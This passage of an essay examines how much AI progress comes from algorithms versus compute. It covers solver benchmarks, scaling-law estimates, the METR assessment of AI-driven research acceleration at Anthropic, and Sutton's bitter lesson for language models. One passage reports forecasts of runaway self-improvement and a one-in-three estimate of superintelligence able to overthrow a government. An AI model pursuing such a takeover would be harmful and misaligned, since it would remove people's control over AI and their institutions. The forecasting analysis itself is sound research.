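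Mathematical programming, which means finding the best plan within given limits, offers a similar comparison. An example is finding the cheapest way to deliver goods with a certain number of trucks. Linear programming allows every quantity to be a fraction, while mixed-integer programming requires some to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. In *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period. Computers had become about 20 times faster at these problems. Better algorithms made solvers a further 9 times faster or so on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones, for total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000 times. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which attributes 42 percent of the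 gain in linear programming and 57 percent in mixed-integer programming to algorithms.

Those shares are probably too low. Many problems that now take seconds were unsolvable in any reasonable time with the old solvers, so nobody can calculate a speed-up for them. The comparison also favored the old solvers by using whichever 2001 solver did best on each problem, which the Zuse Institute Berlin calls the "virtual best" solver.

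Other estimates are much higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up in mixed-integer solvers from 1991 to 2015, excluding gains from faster machines. That is a doubling every 15 months, compared with every three and a half years in the newer comparison. The periods and test problems differ, and some of these estimates come from people who sell the software. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out that one 21-year record of progress in linear programming came from the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, although they think a time limit on the tests understated the progress by making the older solvers look better than they were.

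*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes these gains to decades of small improvements to many parts of the solvers. One part simplifies the problem before the search begins. Another adds constraints that rule out useless fractions. For example, if a budget would cover 2.5 trucks, the solver can add the rule that there are at most two. When such improvements work independently, their benefits multiply, so a steady supply of human ideas can produce exponential progress. This is good evidence for the value of human ingenuity, but it is little evidence about hand-written knowledge of a domain, because the ideas are general methods that apply equally to trucks and power stations.

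### The 22,000-fold estimate

AI researchers express progress from better methods as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method would need to match the newer one. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy with 1/44 of the training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 44.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate for language. They gathered test results for 231 models published from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the scaling law from Hoffmann's team in which both weights and data become more useful every year:

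L = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of weights N and training tokens D. Compute is proportional to N·D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate g + h. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 14 months. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, the compute-equivalent gain would be a factor of about 22,000.

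Actual compute grew even faster, by about a million-fold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale it contributed 58 percent of the total. When Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to explain the improvement between particular models, they attributed 60 to 95 percent of it to compute.

The team acknowledges that this is uncertain. Better methods and larger budgets arrived together, and the data include no direct comparison between an old model and a new one that shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The equation assumes that a new method is worth the same multiple at every scale, but the team also tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well. We therefore can't tell from the historical records whether human ideas brought a constant-factor gain or a steeper curve.

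*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies another problem. Companies choose how much data and compute to use after they have seen how good their methods are. A company with unusually good methods might use only a modest amount of data because it is already ahead, which would make additional data seem less helpful in the records than it really is. The estimate converts a yearly improvement into the amount of data that would have had the same effect, so if data seems nearly useless, a small improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of it.

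One sign of this bias is that Ho and colleagues estimated an exponent for data of about 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. Whitfill concludes that, as a first approximation, the yearly rate of progress could be overstated by a factor of nine. If that applied to the whole estimate, 22,000 would shrink to its ninth root, about 3. But the bias could go the other way if the companies with the best methods tend to use the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated as 93 percent in one case and 16.5 percent in the other. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the range of model sizes in their data.

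### Gains that grow with scale

Rebuilding the old methods avoids this problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to identify the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

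Most of the gains were small. A better way of representing word order gave a gain of a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the simple function inside each unit, gave 1.17. Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it gave 1.87, and a newer optimizer gave 1.67. Changes to the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, made a difference of less than 5 percent.

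The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate factors would make the modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an older LSTM network, but the measured figure was 7.9. Removing one part from a design tuned around it can do more harm than replacing all the parts with older ones that suit each other. KataGo's six improvements may overlap in the same way, in which case their combined gain is less than the factor of nine that their separate values imply.

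The total at this scale was under 100, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes that the team did not test. To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The LSTM's error above a floor of 1.9 fell with an exponent of 0.067, and the modern Transformer's fell with an exponent of 0.093. A Transformer with four of its components returned to roughly their 2017 form had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed the exponent.

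Because the slopes differ, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain depends on scale. An LSTM with compute C has the same error as a Transformer with compute C/f, where the gain f grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the gain. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one.

The researchers then extended the curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 10^22 operations.

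| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The second row is the correction that Hoffmann's team made to Kaplan's scaling law. At large scales its value also grows with compute, because the larger the budget, the more Kaplan's law favored models that were too large and trained on too little data. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain of about 3,360-fold. At 10^16 operations, by contrast, a decade of better algorithms gave a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give.

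The researchers extrapolated the curves by a factor of more than 50,000, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights and, by the usual estimate, took about 2 × 10^17 operations to train. If the difference between the exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain would be anywhere from about 500 to 36,000, and the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. A more serious possibility is that the LSTM exponent would improve with better settings, because people have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost nobody has tried as hard with LSTMs. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers tend to do relatively better on longer ones.

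Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimated gain of 3,360-fold with the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold and find a 6.5-fold gap, which better data or many small inventions could explain. But their estimate covers eleven years and the earlier one covers nine. If the compute needed halved every eight months, the gain over eleven years would be about 90,000-fold, so the gap is more than 25-fold. Either a lot of progress is still unexplained or the earlier estimate was too high, as Whitfill's argument would suggest.

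Their result implies that algorithms can appear to improve exponentially when only compute is growing. In a hypothetical series of Transformers of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last, algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

### The falling price of a given score

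The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The longer report behind it, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the fall at about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, across five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

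That example is a 750-fold fall, much faster than the average, and the rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

If performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, cheaper chips account for only about a sixth of a 13-fold fall in price, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest includes better algorithms, but it can also include lower profit margins and distillation, in which a company trains a small model to imitate a large one. A distilled model is cheap partly because of the compute already spent on the large model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, which would make the fall in price look faster than it is. The price declines are therefore an upper limit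 on how fast algorithms have improved.

### Ideas that put compute to use

In the SAT experiment, how much a faster computer helped depended on the solver's method. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, each using the methods of a different period. The simplest tries a value for one variable, follows the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It solved 6 problems on the computer from 1999 and 4 on the one from 2019. A later solver also identifies which of its choices caused each contradiction and records a new condition that prevents it from repeating the mistake. It solved 31 problems on the older computer and 98 on the newer one. Adding a step that simplified each problem in advance raised the simplest solver's total on the newer computer from 4 to 45.

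In Go, a new algorithm led people to use more compute. After Monte Carlo tree search appeared in 2006, the MoGo team adopted it and in 2008 ran their program on supercomputers. Supercomputers would have helped the older programs little, because those relied on hand-written patterns. A statistical analysis that compares strength with compute attributes the resulting gain to the supercomputer, although the algorithm was the reason for using it.

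The Transformer seems to fit the same pattern. An LSTM passes a summary of fixed size from each word to the next, while a Transformer can look back at any earlier word in the passage. At the smallest scale in the experiments, this change and all the later refinements together cut the compute needed by a factor of about eight. If the extrapolation is roughly right, the change of architecture alone cut it by a factor of hundreds at the scale of 2023's models. A researcher with a small computer could easily have underestimated the idea, and others may have abandoned equally good ones because they never tested them at a large enough scale.

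This is close to what Sutton recommends, since none of these ideas contains knowledge of Go, grammar or any particular SAT problem. It fits less well with the slogan that scale is all you need, because people had to invent the methods that could use the compute. In mixed-integer programming, they had to do so hundreds of times, in small steps. We also cannot credit human knowledge with all the progress that compute leaves unexplained. In the language estimates, that remainder also includes the effect of better training text, which Ho and colleagues could not separate from better algorithms.

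## Whether improvements speed up further improvement

Research produced the methods that put compute to use. If better AI speeds up that research, the gains compound in the strict sense, because each improvement helps produce the next. Economists have an equation for how research turns into progress, and it gives a condition for when such a feedback loop speeds up.

### When a loop accelerates

Charles Jones, an economist, introduced the standard form in 1995:

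(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·R^λ

A is the level of technology, so the left side is its growth rate. For AI, A could be how much a program achieves with each unit of compute. R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps at any one time. λ is usually below 1, because people working on the same problem at once duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder progress becomes as technology advances.

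When people do all the research, R depends mainly on hiring. If R grows by a steady n percent a year, A eventually grows by about (λ/β)·n percent a year, because the growth in effort just offsets the growing difficulty. Technology can therefore improve exponentially without any feedback if the number of researchers grows exponentially.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and doubling A doubles the research it can do. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if λ/β is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

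| λ | β | λ/β | First doubling | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

All three cases have feedback, but only the first accelerates. The middle row is the savings account, with a constant rate of interest. In the top row, the doubling times shrink so fast that A would become infinite in under eight years. That can't happen, so something must eventually change the exponents. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, that limits like this normally turn the growth into an S-shaped curve. In self-play at Hex, improvement levelled off at perfect play, but nobody knows where the limits lie for AI research.

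### How research by people has gone

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They estimated research effort by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so each researcher was contributing about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

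Even so, the ratio λ/β for chips is high, at about 5. Over roughly 43 years, the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If research effort had grown in proportion to chip density, and progress had depended only on that effort, progress would have accelerated sharply. But a denser chip does not design its successor, so this feedback was mostly missing. For the US economy as a whole, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply a ratio of only about a third.

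Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, went further in *Additive Growth* (2022). Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grows by a constant percentage. Philippon argued that it grows by a constant amount, so new ideas add to the stock of knowledge rather than multiply it. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 1.5 points a year, its growth rate falls from 1.5 percent to 0.75 percent after 67 years, when productivity reaches about 200.

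This is probably the best support for the popular view that human knowledge accumulates linearly. One reply is that linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over such a period. Steady growth of about 1 percent a year would also take productivity from 100 to 200 in 67 years, and it would reach 141 halfway through, compared with 150 under linear growth. Errors in measuring productivity could hide much of that difference. Philippon also found that the size of the yearly addition has changed at a few points, including around 1930 in the United States. If the yearly addition increases every century or so, growth is linear within each period but accelerates over the long run.

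More fundamentally, neither result is specifically about hand-written knowledge in Sutton's sense. An economist's "ideas" include the Transformer and Monte Carlo tree search as well as rules for configuring computers, so if ideas get harder to find, so do the methods behind search and learning. The additions in Philippon's account are also constant per year, while the number of researchers has grown many times over, so the addition per researcher has shrunk. The popular reading means linear growth per unit of human work, and on that measure both results suggest growth is slower than linear.

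### Estimates for software

AI research might resemble chip research, with its high ratio, or the wider economy, with its low one. To find out, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied other kinds of software, including the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They measured A by how much less computation later versions needed to play at the same strength. They estimated λ/β at 0.825, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises efficiency by 77 percent, and that a loop with this ratio would slow down.

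But 0.825 is close to 1, and the result depends on what counts as research effort. Researchers could count only the people working on the best chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. Suppose efficiency doubles 3.3 times while the narrow count doubles four times and the broad count doubles three times. The ratio is then 0.825 with the narrow count, which implies that the feedback loop fades, and 1.1 with the broad count, which implies that it accelerates.

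The simplest method divides the growth of A by the growth of R. It works only if both have grown steadily for long enough to settle into balance. Stockfish's progress was not steady, since the switch to a neural network in 2020 caused a sudden jump. Erdil and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that allows for random drift and jumps, and fitted it to several fields. Their 90 percent ranges for four other kinds of software were wide. They also report that in many practical cases, no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming effort has no effect. Effort must have some effect, so the records are evidently too short or too noisy to estimate λ precisely.

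Progress also depends on inputs other than the number of researchers. Software researchers have had more and more compute for their experiments, and an estimate that leaves this out overstates the researchers' contribution. Missing inputs were also a problem for Bloom and colleagues, who wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases but could not count all the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

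Later work has not narrowed the range much. In 2025 the Forethought analysis *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* used values from 0.4 to 3.6, chosen partly by judgement. The loop would soon fade at the lower end of that range and speed up dramatically at the upper end. The historical estimates don't establish which is right.

### AI at work on AI

Parts of the loop already exist. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems have improved chip circuits and found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. Current models also produce or select some of the training data for their successors.

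The most widely cited measure of how much research work AI can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

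Statisticians have examined how far to trust this trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying task length by the same amount does not always add the same difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Progress can therefore look faster or slower than it is, depending on the lengths of the tasks measured. Long tasks are also hard to time. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

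The inputs grew exponentially too, so even a perfectly measured exponential would not prove feedback. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, compute per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplied together and rounded down, these mean that "effective compute" also grew tenfold a year. If the horizon simply rose in proportion to effective compute, it would match the observed trend even if people did all the research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that compute spending at Anthropic, the AI company whose research METR has studied most closely, rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

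A change in the growth rate is better evidence of feedback. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. Growth has sped up, but feedback is only one possible cause. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which people had learned to train by rewarding correct answers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for a later jump, including a much larger model and general skills that carry over between tasks. Todd thought it unlikely at that point that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to explain it.

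### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR then looked for feedback directly. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index as its main measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

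This is the most direct evidence yet that better AI speeds up the making of better AI, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers.

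If the pace really doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose that growth in compute and better algorithms each supplied half of earlier progress. To double the total with compute growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. But finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and progress rises with the square root of each, tripling it with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.)

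The last step of that reasoning depends on β. As ideas get harder to find, the same tenfold help from AI produces less and less progress, so AI has to keep getting more useful just to sustain the doubled pace. A one-time doubling of speed therefore does not show that λ/β exceeds 1, even if AI caused all of it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes AI's share. METR ruled out training compute, which goes into the finished models, as the explanation, but experiments use compute too. If AI let each researcher test more ideas, Anthropic had good reason to give researchers more compute. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent in Tadepalli's model. Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's total spending does not show how much went to experiments. As with the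 SAT solvers, the credit is also hard to divide between AI and compute, since the extra compute may have been worth buying only because AI could use it.

### Whether compute for experiments caps the loop

The dispute over Anthropic's figures is part of a larger one. AI can multiply research labour quickly, since a company can run more copies of a model, but chips take years to design and factories take years to build. If every idea needs an expensive experiment, the extra labour will have to wait for the results.

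How serious this is depends on how well labour can stand in for compute. Let L be labour and K be compute for experiments, both set to 1 today, and suppose the pace of algorithmic progress is

L^0.55 · K^0.45

These are the exponents that Tadepalli uses, from a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With K fixed, ten times the labour gives 3.5 times the pace and a hundred times gives 12.6. Each further tenfold increase helps by the same multiple, so there is no ceiling. Now suppose instead that the pace is

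1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

Ten times the labour then gives 1.8 times the pace, and no amount of labour can more than double it. Both formulas describe research that needs labour and compute. They give nearly the same answer for small changes, so it is hard to tell them apart using data from the years before AI did much of the research.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the acceleration at Anthropic rules out the strictest versions of the bottleneck. Progress sped up about twofold when research labour jumped, even though compute growth did not. By Cotra's reasoning, algorithms had to improve about three times as fast to produce that speedup, which is impossible under the second formula. But the conclusion depends on which of METR's estimates is right. If overall progress sped up only 1.4 times, algorithms had to improve 1.8 times as fast, which is what the second formula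 gives for ten times the labour. The conclusion also depends on Tadepalli being wrong about compute for experiments.

A milder bottleneck could still stop the loop from accelerating. Under the first formula, with compute fixed, only the labour part of research effort feeds back. Acceleration then requires 0.55·λ > β instead of λ > β, so λ/β has to exceed about 1.8 instead of 1. Neither the chess estimate nor the middle of Forethought's range is that high.

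The condition may be too strict, because it assumes that doubling A only doubles the supply of research labour, as if better software only added copies of the same researcher. Better models may also be better at research, choosing more informative experiments and wasting fewer of them. If each doubling of A quadruples useful labour, the threshold falls to about 0.9. Davidson thinks better models have increased research labour much more than expected, since a moderate rise in the capabilities index brought a large increase at Anthropic.

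Compute could also limit the loop if many of the best ideas, like the Transformer, pay off mainly in large models, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips would be unable to find those ideas or benefit from them. Davidson raises this possibility but treats the fact that METR foresaw no bottleneck as some evidence against it. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, which doesn't settle what happens once AI does nearly all the research.

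Research judgement may limit progress before the supply of chips does. Researchers train models by rewarding answers that a program can check, which works well for code and mathematics but badly for choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In real work, models also manage much shorter tasks than METR's trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths at which models succeed 80 percent of the time and found that estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI speeds up only the parts of research that a program can check, people will spend more of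 their time on the rest, and progress will depend on how fast they can do it.

### What researchers expect

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted two researchers who disagree on this question, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). One was Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, whose study of chess software found the ratio of 0.825. The other was Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. They said they disagreed mainly about whether AI could set off a "software-only singularity", a loop that speeds up AI research many times over with roughly fixed compute and data.

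Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20 percent and thought the evidence was too thin to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and expected it to accelerate a great deal after that. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Today's models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and Kokotajlo expected the loop to remove that weakness fairly quickly.

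Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Davidson regards the METR findings as strong evidence that full automation is near but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, and says that it still might not. Forecasts this varied are not surprising, because they depend on a ratio that nobody has measured well. Even if the loop never accelerates, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

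## Large language models: computation or human knowledge

The AI systems that now speed up AI research are large language models. They are an awkward case for the bitter lesson because they use far more computation and take in far more human knowledge than earlier AI systems.

### From human text to checked answers

Developers train these models in stages. In pre-training, the model works through text that people have written and predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". At first the model gives every token in its vocabulary about the same probability. The next token is "Paris", so the training program adjusts the weights to make "Paris" slightly more likely in that position. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue text on almost any subject, because predicting what people write often requires the facts and methods they used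 to write it.

Developers then usually train the model on example answers and ratings from people, so that it follows instructions. Next, they use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The model writes its own solutions in this step, so nobody has to show it one. It might write 64 solutions to a problem, of which the checker accepts four. The training program then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in those four and less likely to repeat those in the other 60.

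A trained model can also use more compute when answering. It can reason longer before giving an answer, or write many answers from which a program selects one. This extra compute improved o1's results in competition mathematics, and OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that more reinforcement learning also improved them.

Trying many answers is a form of search, and reinforcement learning is Sutton's own field, so both fit his advice. The dispute is mainly about pre-training.

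### Sutton's verdict

Patel raised this question with Sutton in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), and Sutton saw a case for both answers. He said that language models use massive computation and scale with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale much further. If they do, language models will be another example of the bitter lesson, overtaken by more scalable methods as hand-written chess knowledge was.

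Sutton's main objection to large language models is that in pre-training they don't learn from the consequences of what they say. A chess program that makes a bad move may lose the game, which is evidence about the move. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict what a person would say next, but it gets no evidence about whether that was a good thing to say. Sutton therefore denies that pre-training gives a model any prior knowledge, because he thinks knowledge has to be something an agent can test against what happens. He also objects that the models stop learning once people start using them.

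Patel answered that reinforcement learning does give a language model a goal, such as solving a mathematics problem. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is a matter of computation, while an agent has to learn about the physical world from what happens in it. This concedes a lot, because much of programming resembles mathematics in this respect, and reinforcement learning has worked best for language models in those two subjects.

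Patel expanded on his argument about a week later in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He compared human text to fossil fuel, a limited resource that people needed to reach a better one. He argued that nobody could train a model to win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by reinforcement learning alone, because the model needs a reasonable starting point before it can get any answers right.

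Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a problem's only correct solution is ten tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. An untrained model would write that solution about once in 10^47 attempts, so in practice it would never receive its first reward. A pre-trained model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would receive one almost immediately. An untrained model would succeed more often on easier problems, but someone would have to devise them. Go does not have this difficulty, because one of two random players always wins. AlphaGo Zero's success without human games is therefore weak evidence that a system for mathematics or programming could succeed without human text.

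Sutton answered that a researcher could start with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad". He again suggested that people get locked into the first approach, but said he was speculating. AlphaGo is a counterexample to "always". It started from human games and became superhuman, and the same company dropped the human games a year later. Companies that build language models have also moved beyond pure imitation and now use a great deal of reinforcement learning.

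### The era of experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data should be replaced. They say that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that such data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. Human ratings also limit what a model can learn, because it can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

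They want agents to learn over long periods from their measurable effects on the world. A health assistant might use a person's resting heart rate and sleep, and a tutor might use exam results. The user would still choose the goal and could say when the agent was pursuing the wrong thing, so a little human data would direct a lot of independent learning. They argue that imitation is not enough, because an agent that had learned to reason from people 300 years ago might have explained physics in Newton's terms and would have needed experiments to get any further.

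Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by trial and error with a proof checker, so people wrote only about one proof in a thousand. This supports their claim about where most of the data will come from, but AlphaProof began with human knowledge and then went well beyond it, as Patel would predict.

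Sutton has since given a more general reason for learning from experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, he and his former student Javed explain what they call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent's knowledge will therefore always be a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. For example, no training set can cover in advance what a particular customer likes or how a particular robot's motors will wear.

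Javed applied the same argument to synthetic data, which is training data generated by a program. To generate data for teaching a drone to navigate by echolocation, an expert would first have to work out what good data looks like, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. The interviewer objected that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it. His reply shows that simulation takes human work, but the cars are still an example of training on synthetic data succeeding.

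The big world hypothesis is a good argument that agents should keep learning after their release, but not that they should skip pre-training, because an agent can start with human text and still learn from experience. Sutton accepts this in principle, as he did in his essay, and said in the same interview that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed also had no objection to pre-training as such. He agreed that the programming tool Cursor already updates some of its models from their use, although in batches that combine many users.

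Two new companies plan to test these ideas. One is Oak Lab, which Sutton and Javed founded in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, their first research post is about noise. Standard training methods adjust all of a network's weights after every error, even when the error was random and contained nothing to learn. Their method, NetworkIDBD, learns which signals are worth learning from. The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In its wider design, OaK, an agent sets itself subproblems, learns skills that solve them, and plans with those skills. Sutton does not think anyone can build the full design yet, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), a report on a talk he gave in July.

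Fortune (2026) reported that Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to start the other company, Ineffable Intelligence. It plans to use no pre-training and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital. Such a system would test Sutton's claim that human text will hold AI back. If one overtook language models at a wide range of tasks, he would be right about them. Until then, his claim is a forecast based on earlier cases.

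### Human data as a loophole

Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, thinks the problem is how people apply the lesson to language. In Rogers's soft reading of Sutton, approaches that rely on human knowledge have lost to those that rely on computation. That reading depends on whose knowledge counts. Rogers accepts that Sutton meant the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, but this leaves what Rogers calls a giant loophole, because it ignores the knowledge that other people supplied through the training data.

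The loophole matters little in chess and Go, where a program can generate as many games as needed, from whatever positions it needs to practise, and each game gives equally reliable information. Text has to be written by people, so developers must use what exists, and the quality of a text depends on why someone wrote it. Rogers concludes that language models work because of the scale of human data as well as computation, and that scaling has made AI more dependent on handcrafted knowledge while giving researchers less control over it. If so, the hard reading, that scale is all you need, fails unless "scale" includes more human writing.

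Developers now test which mixtures of training text raise a model's scores on chosen benchmarks, and select their data accordingly. Rogers thinks this is much like the work of early AI builders, who wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. Collecting examples works for common cases, which almost any large sample of text will cover. But nobody knows which rare cases a model has missed, so developers can only correct failures one at a time as they appear.

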